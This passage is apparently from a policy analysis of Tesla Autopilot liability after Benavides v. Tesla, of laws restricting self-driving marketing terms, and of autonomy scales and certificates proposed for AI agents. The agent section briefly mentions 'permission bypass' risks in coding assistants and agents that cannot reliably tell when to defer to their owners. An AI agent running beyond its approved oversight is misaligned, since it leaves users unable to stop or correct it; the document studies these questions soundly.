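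Robertson, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, traces the problem to a 1983 paper on industrial plants by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator with whatever they could not automate. The operator then has less to do and gets less practice, but still has to perform well in the rare moments that are hardest.

Drivers may also lose the small scares that keep them careful. Someone who glances at a phone in an ordinary car may look up to find the car drifting, and hesitate to do it again. If lane centring prevents the drift, the driver doesn't get that scare. Robertson cites research in which drivers using Level 1 or 2 automation took up to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than people driving manually. At 62 mph, a car travels another 42 metres in that time.

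These systems could still make driving safer on average. Robertson quotes a hypothetical example from the technology writer Brad Templeton, in which 90 percent of drivers supervise well and halve their risk, while 10 percent supervise badly and double theirs. Total risk would fall by 35 percent, though the careless drivers would endanger everyone near them. The real figures are uncertain. When the transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted Autopilot's crash statistics, he found that much of its apparent advantage came from people using it on freeways, where crashes are rarer.

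A driver's attention also depends on design details that the SAE levels don't cover. Some cars let the driver make small steering corrections without switching lane centring off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey in which owners of such cars were 40 to 48 percent less likely than others to say they would drive with their hands off the wheel.

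These studies can't show how a feature's name affects crashes. Tesla may be able to estimate the effect, because it has renamed both of its main features and records how often drivers ignore warnings. A drop in ignored warnings after the renaming would be some evidence that names matter, but Tesla's frequent software changes could also explain it.

### The moral crumple zone

After a crash, such a driver may become what Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls a "moral crumple zone". The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. The human operator takes the blame for a failure that they only partly controlled, and the technology and its maker look better than they should.

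Robertson thinks jurors, who know from their own lives what it means to speed or look at a phone, may blame a driver for doing so even when an attentive driver could hardly have avoided the crash. But some experiments suggest the opposite. In one that she cites, sitting judges assigned more fault to an autonomous vehicle than to a human driver who caused the same accident, and awarded more in damages. In another, people tended to blame the automation even after reading that the human had made errors when taking over.

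Carmakers argue more simply that a Level 2 driver is supposed to supervise and can take over at any moment, so the driver is fully responsible for whatever happens. A BMW spokesperson said after a fatal crash in 2022 that "the driver always remains responsible". The argument has some force, since it would be odd if buying a steering aid reduced a driver's duty to watch the road.

Robertson replies that American law already allows courts to hold both the driver and the company responsible. Under product-liability law, makers are expected to plan for misuse they can reasonably foresee, and decades of research have made inattention foreseeable. Telling drivers to stay alert may not be enough. Under a widely followed statement of the law, a company that can reasonably design a danger out of its product must do so rather than just warn about it, especially if users are likely to ignore the warning.

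Marketing affects how seriously people take the warnings. A 2016 Tesla video opened with the words "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Robertson points out that a buyer who believed this would read every later disclaimer as written for lawyers. The company has then encouraged the driver to relax while keeping the right to blame the driver for doing so.

She also thinks shared responsibility is the better policy, because liability should fall on whoever can most easily prevent the harm. A carmaker can block a feature on unsuitable roads in every car it sells, while each driver has to resist boredom on every trip. But she accepts that some victims will get nothing from the company. A system can fail without being legally defective, for example in a situation that nobody could have programmed for at the time. Proving a design defect may mean paying experts to analyse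 secret code, and states disagree about whether a driver's negligence should reduce the company's share.

### Convictions and Tesla's early wins

Until 2025, courts mostly blamed drivers. In 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla ran a red light near Los Angeles with Autopilot engaged and killed Gilberto Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and received probation in 2023. That year Rafaela Vasquez, the operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, pleaded guilty to endangerment and also received probation. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla or Uber.

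The two companies had classed their systems at different levels, but the person at the wheel faced charges in both cases. Elish's idea only partly fits these cases, because both people could have braked if they had been watching the road.

Tesla also won two civil trials in California in 2023. In April a Los Angeles jury awarded nothing to Justine Hsu, whose Model S had hit a kerb on a city street while on Autopilot. Jurors told Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned that the car did not drive itself. In October another jury rejected a claim that a manufacturing defect had made Micah Lee's Model 3 swerve off a highway, killing him and injuring two passengers.

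The Hsu verdict supports the carmakers' argument, since the warnings seem to have persuaded the jury. The Lee verdict is much less informative about Level 2, because the jury was not deciding whether Tesla should have designed Autopilot differently. A software flaw is more naturally a design defect than a manufacturing defect, since the software is usually identical in every car.

### Benavides v. Tesla

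In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami returned the first major verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot's top speed on that kind of road was 45 mph, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

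Much of what the two sides agreed on before trial helped Tesla, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Neither side disputed that Autopilot was a Level 2 system or that McGee had failed to do what Level 2 requires of a driver. If he had been looking, he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds before reaching it at his speed. He testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for stopping at signs.

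Other facts in the order helped the victims:

- The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alert about them or brake.
- Autopilot gave up, with only a visual alert, 1.65 seconds before impact. The car was then about 150 feet away.
- Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere.
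- In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shuts off because the driver has ignored repeated warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned it on again.

The strikeouts provide evidence of actual behaviour, which the surveys lack. Tesla's own records showed that a driver repeatedly failed to supervise Autopilot, and the company did not significantly restrict his use of it.

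#### What the jury decided

The lawsuit originally made claims over the car's design, manufacture and warnings, and for negligent misrepresentation, but the jury based its verdict on design and warnings. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features that the victims said the car should have had. One would have prevented Autopilot from working on roads like the one where the crash happened, another would have monitored the driver with a camera, and the third would have braked for hazards outside the car's lane.

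Jurors put 33 percent of the blame on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks down what Tesla owes:

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tesla's share of compensation for Benavides Leon's estate | $19.5 million |
| Tesla's share of compensation for Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
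| **Total** | **$242.6 million** |

If $42.6 million is 33 percent of the victims' losses, the total is about $129 million. The jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame, but with punitive damages the company must pay nearly twice the entire loss.

#### What part the marketing played

The evidence that advertising had misled McGee himself was weak. Nothing showed that he had seen the 2016 video or heard what Musk said about the car, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. He had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of drivers with their hands off the wheel. He also believed a car on Autopilot would stop for a parked vehicle.

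That would make a weak misrepresentation case, because there is little evidence that he relied on a false statement. Marketing is easier to connect to a design-defect claim, because Florida courts can judge a design by what an ordinary consumer would expect. Advertising can therefore count even if a particular driver didn't see it.

The victims' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, made trust in the company a theme of the trial. In his closing argument, he said that even the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. He later credited the verdict partly to Tesla's "misrepresentations" of what Autopilot could do. He had an interest in interpreting the verdict that way, and juries do not give reasons for their decisions.

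Tesla seems to agree that the marketing hurt its case. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the judge should not have let jurors hear Musk's statements. But it also objected to the evidence about the car's data and other Autopilot crashes, so any of these could have contributed to the $200 million.

#### The appeal

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

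Tesla's supporters say that McGee caused the crash. In its brief, the Chamber argues that he overrode the car's safety features, that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the features the victims wanted were not standard at the time. The last point is true, but Cadillac was already using a camera to watch drivers' eyes in 2019, so Tesla could have known that such a design was feasible.

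Tesla has a stronger argument about cause. The victims' experts conceded that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. They blamed his complacency and confusion about what Autopilot could do. That explanation is plausible but hard to prove in an individual case. The question will come up again in other crashes. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found that the driver in a later fatal crash in Texas had pressed the accelerator all the way down and "overrode" Autopilot. McGee had pressed his no more than 20 percent of the way, and both sides agreed that Autopilot was still at least partly engaged.

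The punitive damages look more vulnerable. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that they have no legal basis when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Tesla's supporters say that Florida law bars punitive damages if a product met industry standards. In 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow them in another fatal Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, which Tesla cites repeatedly. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the judgment overturned, or at least the punitive damages capped at three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

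Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial. Leaving aside interest and legal fees, and assuming that the compensation stands unless Tesla wins outright, that decision could turn out as follows:

| Result of the appeal | Tesla pays | Compared with settling |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $242.6 million | $182.6 million more |
| Punitive damages capped at three times compensation | $170.4 million | $110.4 million more |
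| Punitive damages equal to compensation | $85.2 million | $25.2 million more |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | $17.4 million less |
| Tesla wins outright | Nothing | $60 million less |

### What a Level 2 filing is worth in court

In *Benavides*, Tesla lost even though nobody challenged the Level 2 classification, but the classification probably reduced Tesla's share of the blame. It defined McGee's job as the driver, and he admitted that he had not done it. The jury assigned him two thirds of the blame, which spared Tesla about $86 million in compensation, twice what it owes on that part of the award.

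The filing protects a company better against its own customers than against strangers. If McGee had been injured and sued, his share of the fault would have counted against him. Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing beside a parked car and had never agreed to supervise the driving system.

A company can classify its system correctly under J3016 and still have to pay damages if a jury finds the design unsafe. The victims criticized Tesla's design for not limiting which roads drivers could use the system on and for not monitoring drivers with a camera, though J3016 requires neither at Level 2.

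The verdict's effect on the cost of an overclaim is harder to estimate, because the jury did not assign separate damages to the name. A carmaker worried about a similar case could keep a bold name but improve driver monitoring and limit the roads where the system works. Changing only the name would leave it open to the same design claims. The verdict therefore gives companies a more direct reason to improve supervision than to tone down their advertising, though exaggerated advertising makes it easier for plaintiffs to seek punitive damages.

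The $243 million verdict equals a year of "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" subscriptions from about 205,000 customers at $99 a month. Tesla could easily survive one such verdict, but a long series would be harder to survive. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla has since settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits and that dozens are pending. The verdict has probably raised the price of those settlements, since both sides now know what a jury might do.

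Raising a carmaker's share of crash costs at Level 2 from 20 to 33 percent is unlikely to persuade it to file at Level 3. In the profit model, the increase would add only about $8 million to its costs, far less than the $57 million cost of moving to Level 3. Punitive damages could close that gap, but only if juries awarded them often and appeals courts let them stand.

State legislators could also reduce companies' liability again. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems and restrict punitive damages against them stalled in committee in March 2026, according to a report on the Chinese site 凤凰网科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Its sponsor can reintroduce it in a later session.

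## Laws on what a driving system may be called

A verdict like the one in *Benavides* comes years after the advertising, and the jury doesn't explain how much the name mattered. California, Britain and China have written rules on the names companies may give driver assistance systems. Germany has relied on its general law against misleading advertising.

| | Who must comply | What they may not do | Who enforces it | Penalty |
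|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 1398, 2022) | Carmakers and dealers | Name or market a Level 2 feature in language that suggests the car is autonomous | California DMV | Possible suspension of the licence to make or sell cars |
| Britain (2024 Act) | Anyone promoting products or services in the course of business | Use eight reserved terms for an unauthorised car, or confuse users about whether it can drive itself | Transport secretary | Unlimited fine, up to two years in prison, or both; injunctions |
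| China (February 2025 guide) | Makers of cars with Level 2 systems | Suggest that drivers can use the system as automated driving | Industry ministry and market regulator | None in the guide itself; general advertising law allows fines |
| Germany (unfair-competition law) | Any business | Mislead buyers | Competitors and trade associations, by suing | Injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach |

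### California

California's governor signed SB 1398 in September 2022, two months after the DMV brought its case against Tesla under an older advertising law. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1398* (2022) prohibits language that would lead a reasonable person to believe that a feature makes the car autonomous or has functions it lacks. Sellers must also give buyers a notice describing what the feature can and cannot do, including when they add the feature through a software update. Complying with the law doesn't limit a company's liability for negligence or a defective product.

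The law applies only to Level 2 features as J3016 defines them. That classification depends on the maker's own design intent, and the law gives nobody a new power to question it.

California's SB 1398 lists no forbidden names, so someone has to judge whether each one would mislead a reasonable person. *California Bans Tesla From Calling Tech ‘Full Self Driving’* (Hope, 2022) nevertheless reported that the state had banned the name "Full Self-Driving". Tesla kept using "Full Self-Driving Capability" after the law took effect in 2023, and the DMV later closed its case against Tesla with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" still on sale. Apart from the notice it requires, SB 1398 seems to have added little to the DMV's existing powers.

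### Britain

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* contains two marketing offences. Section 78 reserves certain words for cars that the government has authorised as able to drive themselves, or has listed under an earlier Act. Ministers had to choose those words separately, and they laid the list before Parliament in July 2026. Section 79 covers any commercial communication likely to confuse users about whether an unauthorised car can travel autonomously, safely and legally. According to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026), both offences should take effect on 7 January 2027.

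The eight terms are "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". Grammatical variants count too. A company may still use "automated" or "autonomous" for a single feature, such as autonomous emergency braking, as Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) explains.

*Automated vehicles* (2025), a consultation by the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), gives examples of how the government expected the first offence to work. A company that calls an unauthorised car "self-driving" commits the offence even if it adds that the car operates "under human supervision". On that reading, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" would be illegal in Britain for an unauthorised car. Promising self-driving "subject to regulatory approval" would also be illegal.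 A television advertisement truthfully stating that the maker had applied for authorisation would be illegal too, because viewers might remember only the association with self-driving.

The list leaves out "Autopilot". The government thought a company might be able to use such a brand name without misleading anyone, so it left the name to section 79, under which a court would consider the marketing as a whole. It did the same with "robotaxi" and "AI driver", according to Solicitors Journal's *New regulations protect terms for vehicles*. A company can therefore still choose a suggestive name, though it may have to defend it later under section 79.

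A company cannot defend itself under section 79 by proving that its car drives well, because the court must assume that an unauthorised car can't drive itself safely and legally. Directors and managers can be personally guilty if they consented to the offence or let it happen through neglect.

Misleading claims may also break general consumer law. Morgan Lewis notes that Britain's competition authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for this without going to court first. A large carmaker would lose far more from the maximum fine than from a month without sales in California.

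### China

China's industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on 25 February 2025, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. Its annex, gov.cn's *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*, bars companies from using wording that suggests a Level 2 system can serve as an automated driving system. Any information they give consumers about the system's level, abilities and limits must be true and complete.

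On 29 March a Xiaomi SU7 crashed while using driver assistance, and three students died. The ministry responded in April by telling nearly 60 companies at a meeting to stop advertising driver assistance with terms such as "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" (Profit's *China bans ‘smart’ and ‘autonomous’ terms in car ads*). Xiaomi renamed its "Pilot Pro" system "Assisted Driving Pro", and CCAV reported that other carmakers made similar changes. Chinese carmakers need the ministry's approval to sell new models, which probably made them comply faster than Tesla did in California.

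In August 2025, SAMR and MIIT proposed tougher supervision in *市场监管总局 工业和信息化部关于加强智能网联新能源汽车产品召回、生产一致性监督管理与规范宣传的通知* (2025). Under the proposal, SAMR, the market regulator, would inspect advertising and have technical specialists assess exaggerated claims. Companies could not promote a car's performance in ways that encouraged people to drive unreasonably fast. The consultation closed in September 2025, after which Digital Policy Alert's *Notice on strengthening recall, production consistency supervision, and standardised publicity* (2025) still listed the draft as under consideration.

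China's binding standard for driver-assistance systems, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) lists requirements for data recording, how the system communicates with the driver, user instructions and training. Regulators will assess the systems through track tests, road trials and document reviews, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). Neither account mentions a rule on names.

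The standard may still affect companies' choice of level more than a naming rule would. Compulsory tests for Level 2 would narrow the cost gap between Levels 2 and 3, giving companies less reason to file a system as Level 2. But China is also preparing a mandatory standard for automated driving systems, which could widen the gap again.

### Germany

Germany's vehicle regulator, the KBA, asked Tesla in October 2016 to stop using "Autopilot" in advertisements, according to DW's *Germany to Tesla* (2016). Tesla kept the name, and the Wettbewerbszentrale, an industry-backed association that brings cases over unfair advertising, then took the company to court.

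A Munich court ruled against Tesla in July 2020, as The Truth About Cars' *'Language!': German Court Slaps Tesla for Bad Words* (2020) reported. The judges assessed Tesla's advertising against the SAE scale and found that cars with Level 2 functions were "still a long way from autonomous driving", according to Automotive Fleet. A low level can help a carmaker blame the driver after a crash, but here it helped the association suing Tesla show that the advertising overstated what the cars could do.

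But two years later, Loveday (2022) reported in *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany* that Tesla had won the case. Neither the regulator's request nor the lawsuit had permanently removed "Autopilot" from German advertising.

### "Tesla Assisted Driving"

Tesla changed the name of its other system when it needed Germany's support. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle regulator, RDW, approved a version of "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" that was more restricted than the American one, but stated that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops ‘Self-Driving’ Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

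Seven other EU countries then granted national approvals, and Tesla was seeking a vote to approve the system across the EU (Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026)). Germany's transport ministry thought the name was misleading because the driver had to pay attention throughout. According to Lambert, Tesla offered the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" in talks with the ministry in September. It also agreed to cap the car's speed at 10 percent over the limit, whereas the Dutch version could reportedly go up to 50 percent over. In return, Germany backed EU-wide approval.

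By 9 October Tesla was using the new name on its European sites, while its American site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Drivers had to supervise the system under either name. Tesla had defended its American names through years of litigation, but it gave one up in Europe within weeks, without a fine or court order, when doing so could help open a large market.

Tesla kept much of its sales pitch under the new name. Lambert found that its German page was a translation of the American one with the product name replaced. Tesla still promised that the car would drive its owner "almost anywhere" under supervision, and the page ended with a section on robotaxis headed "The future is autonomous". The agreed speed limit may do more for safety than the new name, since it changes how the car drives.

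### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment, which Tesla invoked in its California case, doesn't protect misleading advertisements. To restrict a truthful advertisement, a state must show that the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary, under the test the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Central Hudson* (1980).

SB 1398 should usually survive a challenge in an American court, because it covers only language that would mislead a reasonable person. A British-style list of restricted terms would be much harder to defend. The British government acknowledges that section 78 can cover true statements, and a judge would probably ask why a clear disclaimer wouldn't be enough.

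CCAV responds that people don't absorb every qualification in an advertisement, which is plausible, especially when the name is large and the disclaimer is small. But the rule also stops a company from telling buyers about a real ability that the government has not yet authorised. British law allows proportionate limits on commercial speech, so the objection is less likely to succeed in Britain.

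### Executives' posts and demonstration videos

Executives can create false impressions without using a product's official name. The British offences do not cover communications with investors, so they would probably not apply to Musk's forecasts on earnings calls, even though buyers read about those forecasts in the news.

A person anywhere in the world can commit the British offences through a post on social media, which counts as directed at users if its audience is likely to include them. A prosecutor would still have to show that the post was made in the course of business and promoted a product or service. Bringing an executive who lives abroad before a British court could be harder than proving the offence.

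California's law binds manufacturers and dealers and covers feature names and "marketing materials". It is unclear from the statute whether a chief executive's post about a car counts as marketing by the manufacturer. A court could decide that it does, but the company could argue that the post was a personal opinion or a prediction.

SB 1398 also refers to "language", so it might not cover a silent video of someone riding with their hands in their lap, though the state's older advertising law might. Section 79 of the British Act covers communications of any kind, and CCAV gives the example of an advertisement that shows an unauthorised car operating without a driver. The advertisement would be illegal even if it were for insurance. China's February guide bans suggestive wording in names and marketing, but it also bans misleading publicity in general, which could include a video.

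Tesla's video of 93-year-old Lois running errands would be a harder case. She is a real user, and even without any of the eight reserved words, the video suggests that the car can drive for her. A British court would have to decide whether the video was likely to confuse people about what the car can do. Customers who film themselves for fun are not acting in the course of business, but a company that reposts their videos to promote its cars probably is.

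### Beliefs and filed levels

Naming rules can quickly change the words companies use, as Xiaomi showed, but there is less evidence that they change what drivers believe. CCAV cites surveys by Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, in which 53 percent of British drivers in 2018 and 52 percent in 2022 thought they could already buy a car that drove itself. Repeating the survey after January 2027 would help show whether the new rules work, though news about real driverless taxis could also change the answers.

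British government research found that the media, advertising and branding shape what drivers understand about automation, and that few people regularly consult the Highway Code. This supports regulating advertisements, but it also means that a product's name is only one of many influences on drivers. The IIHS survey of Super Cruise users suggested that owners also learn from the car itself, so a new name will probably help first-time buyers most.

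The rules do even less to change the levels companies file. A company can usually comply by choosing a plainer name and keeping its Level 2 filing, as Tesla did in Europe. Britain gives companies some reason to claim a higher level, because only an authorised car can carry the reserved words. But as in the profit model, a company would do so only if the bold name brought in enough to cover the extra costs.

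All four approaches mainly target exaggerated claims. China's requirement that information be "complete" might cover a company that understated its system's abilities, but the examples in the guide concern exaggeration. A carmaker can still design a very capable system for a supervising driver and sell it as "assisted driving" without breaking any of these rules.

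## The autonomy scales proposed for AI agents

California and China could write naming rules for Level 2 cars because carmakers already shared an autonomy scale, but companies that sell AI agents have no shared scale. Researchers, companies and public bodies have proposed at least ten scales for agents since 2023, and an agent that ranks low on one can rank high on another.

### What autonomy means for an agent

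An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act toward a goal a user has set. A chatbot can list available flights, while an agent can also book one. An agent has tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and orchestration code that passes the model's instructions to the tools and returns the results.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an online shop's checkout page. The agent edits files and runs tests by typing commands on the programmer's laptop. At first it shows each command and waits for approval. After approving forty commands, the programmer changes a setting to let the agent run commands without asking, and goes to lunch. The model, tools and task stay the same.

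*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 agents and found that the command-line ones asked for confirmation before sensitive steps such as editing files and running commands. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, by Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), lists "permission bypass" modes among the risks of coding assistants.

An agent's autonomy depends on which actions it may take, how often it must ask for approval, and who can stop it. If a programmer changes only how often the agent asks and then goes to lunch, they can still stop it, but they probably won't notice a reason to until they return.

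*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes autonomy from agency, the range of actions an agent can take. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has less agency and more autonomy than one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that an agent's autonomy depends on its prompts, permissions and orchestration code, and on the sandboxing that confines it to part of a computer. It argues that legal definitions miss these details. A carmaker makes most of the equivalent choices before selling the car, but the programmer changed one of the agent's settings in a few seconds.

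### Levels named for the user's role

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of autonomy as part of a wider scale for artificial general intelligence. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a compendium of ways to evaluate agents, lists the levels from lowest to highest as tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. Higher levels become possible as AI grows more capable. Each level has typical risks, such as over-reliance at level 1 and mass job losses at level 4. The levels describe ways of using AI, and Morris and colleagues didn't set up a procedure for labelling products.

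Feng and colleagues, at the University of Washington, named their levels for the user instead:

- **L1, operator:** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- **L2, collaborator:** Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
- **L3, consultant:** The agent leads the work and asks for the user's preferences and expertise.
- **L4, approver:** The agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action.
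- **L5, observer:** The user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

A "consultant" is therefore the AI at Morris's level 2 and the human at Feng's L3.

The L levels grade how much user involvement an agent's design calls for. Feng and colleagues argue that the developer can choose the level separately from the agent's capability. They illustrate this by describing how an agent with the same model and tools would handle the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, at each level.

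The coding agent is hard to place because it partly fits both L1 and L4. Feng and colleagues say that a capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, which suggests L1. But an L1 user does the long-term planning, whereas this agent works out how to fix the bug on its own. A programmer who only approves commands seems more like L4's approver.

After the programmer changes the setting, the agent could be L4 or L5. Strictly, an L5 agent gives its user no way to redirect it, so if the programmer could still type a new instruction, a developer could call the agent L4 even though nobody was at the laptop. Feng and colleagues point out that an L4 agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous may be about as risky as an L5 agent that does it alone. They also worry that bored users will approve requests without reading them, much as drivers stop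 watching the road.

Staufer and colleagues, who include Feng, graded commercial products on this scale. Most covered a range of levels. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent ran from L2 to L4, and Perplexity's Comet browser from L4 to L5. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, was graded L1 to L3 while a customer was designing an agent and L5 once the agent ran on automatic triggers.

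Outsiders can evidently assign these levels, but the researchers relied heavily on what developers had published and did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies made substantive comments. When an agent's level is given as a range, a seller that had to state a single level could choose the lower end for a regulator and the upper end for customers.

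### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate as a check on the developer's choice of level. The certificate is a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate. It applies to one set of technical specifications, such as the model, prompts and tools, and to one operating environment. Other developers and agents could read it in the agent's metadata.

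A third party would issue the certificate. It could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer chooses a level and writes an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher.
2. The developer gives the issuer the case and a working copy of the agent.
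3. The issuer runs its own private evaluations.
4. If the results support the case, the issuer grants the certificate. Otherwise it asks for a revised agent or a revised case.

A change to the agent or its environment can invalidate the certificate. For example, if the developer adds a tool that can alter a database, the agent may need approval in situations the issuer never tested. The developer must then repeat the procedure, though the issuer could review minor updates more quickly.

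Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is L5. If it falls short, they try again with a user who gives approvals and refusals, as at L4, then with one who offers advice, as at L3, and so on down the scale. If the required success rate is 80 percent, an agent that completes 60 percent of the tasks alone, 70 percent with approvals and 85 percent with advice would be L3.

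The test that Feng and colleagues propose doesn't fit their definition of the levels very well. If a coding agent has to ask before each command, it stalls in the first round because nobody answers. In the second round the evaluator approves its commands, so it finishes the tasks and is graded L4, although an agent that must always ask is supposed to have low autonomy. Evaluators would also read the interaction logs and could lower the grade for such frequent requests, but that would be a matter of judgment. The test also gives a lower level to an agent that makes more mistakes, even if its developer designed it to work alone. The result therefore depends partly on capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to separate from autonomy.

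Because the certificate states a maximum, it should reflect the most autonomous setting a user can choose. A developer with an L1 certificate would then have to remove the option to run unattended or apply for a higher level. But Feng and colleagues do not say whether a permission setting like the programmer's counts as part of the specifications. They also propose no penalty for an agent that exceeds its certificate and do not make certification compulsory.

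### Levels adapted from SAE

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt the six SAE levels directly in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Their scale runs from A.0, where the agent can act only as dictated by its principal (the person or system that directs it), to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction. They graded four systems themselves by describing what each could do. They put ChatGPT-3.5 at level A.2, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3, and a Waymo car at A.4. AlphaGo and Claude share a level even though AlphaGo can affect only a game board, so they also grade an agent's effect on the world, the complexity of its goals and the range of its tasks.

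The proposed scale recommends more oversight at higher levels of autonomy. An A.1 agent might need only periodic review, while an A.4 agent might need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. No regulator enforces these recommendations.

Level A.4 for AI agents doesn't match SAE Level 4 for cars. At SAE Level 4, the system handles fallback by itself. At A.4, the agent works independently in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold. The principal's role is closer to the human's at SAE Level 3, so a buyer who knows the car levels could expect too much of a "level 4" agent.

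The coding agent is probably at level A.2 while the programmer has to stay engaged, and at A.3 or A.4 once that is no longer required. But if autonomy is a capacity, changing a setting shouldn't affect it, and the agent could have been at A.3 all along.

Another six-level scale, which Mirsky proposed in 2025, copies a technical requirement from SAE Level 3. An agent reaches L3 on Mirsky's scale only if it can recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a human. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) used this scale to grade agents that sent emails, managed files and ran commands on their own. It placed them at L2 because they could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners. By that standard, the coding agent could stay at L2 even while it runs unattended, because the programmer's setting doesn't make it any better at recognising its limits.

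### Scores from an agent's code

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by inspecting their orchestration code, without running them. It scores five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy: the actions available, the environment, how the parts of the system interact, how the system involves humans, and how easily people can monitor it. It doesn't combine the scores into one level.

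The method was developed for AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. AutoGen's "human_input_mode" setting has three values. With "always", the agent seeks human input after every step. With "never", it doesn't wait for input once it has started. "Terminate" receives the middle score.

If the coding agent ran on AutoGen, the programmer would in effect have switched it from "always" to "never". Its score for human involvement would jump from the lowest autonomy to the highest. Its score for actions would stay at the highest level, because an agent that can run code can do almost anything software can. Its environment score would also stay the same, at the highest level on an open laptop or the middle level inside a container, which isolates the agent from the rest of the machine.

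Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications. Seven got the highest autonomy score for human involvement, and eight for actions. Their overall agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers agreed fairly well about human involvement (0.65) but poorly about actions (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework.

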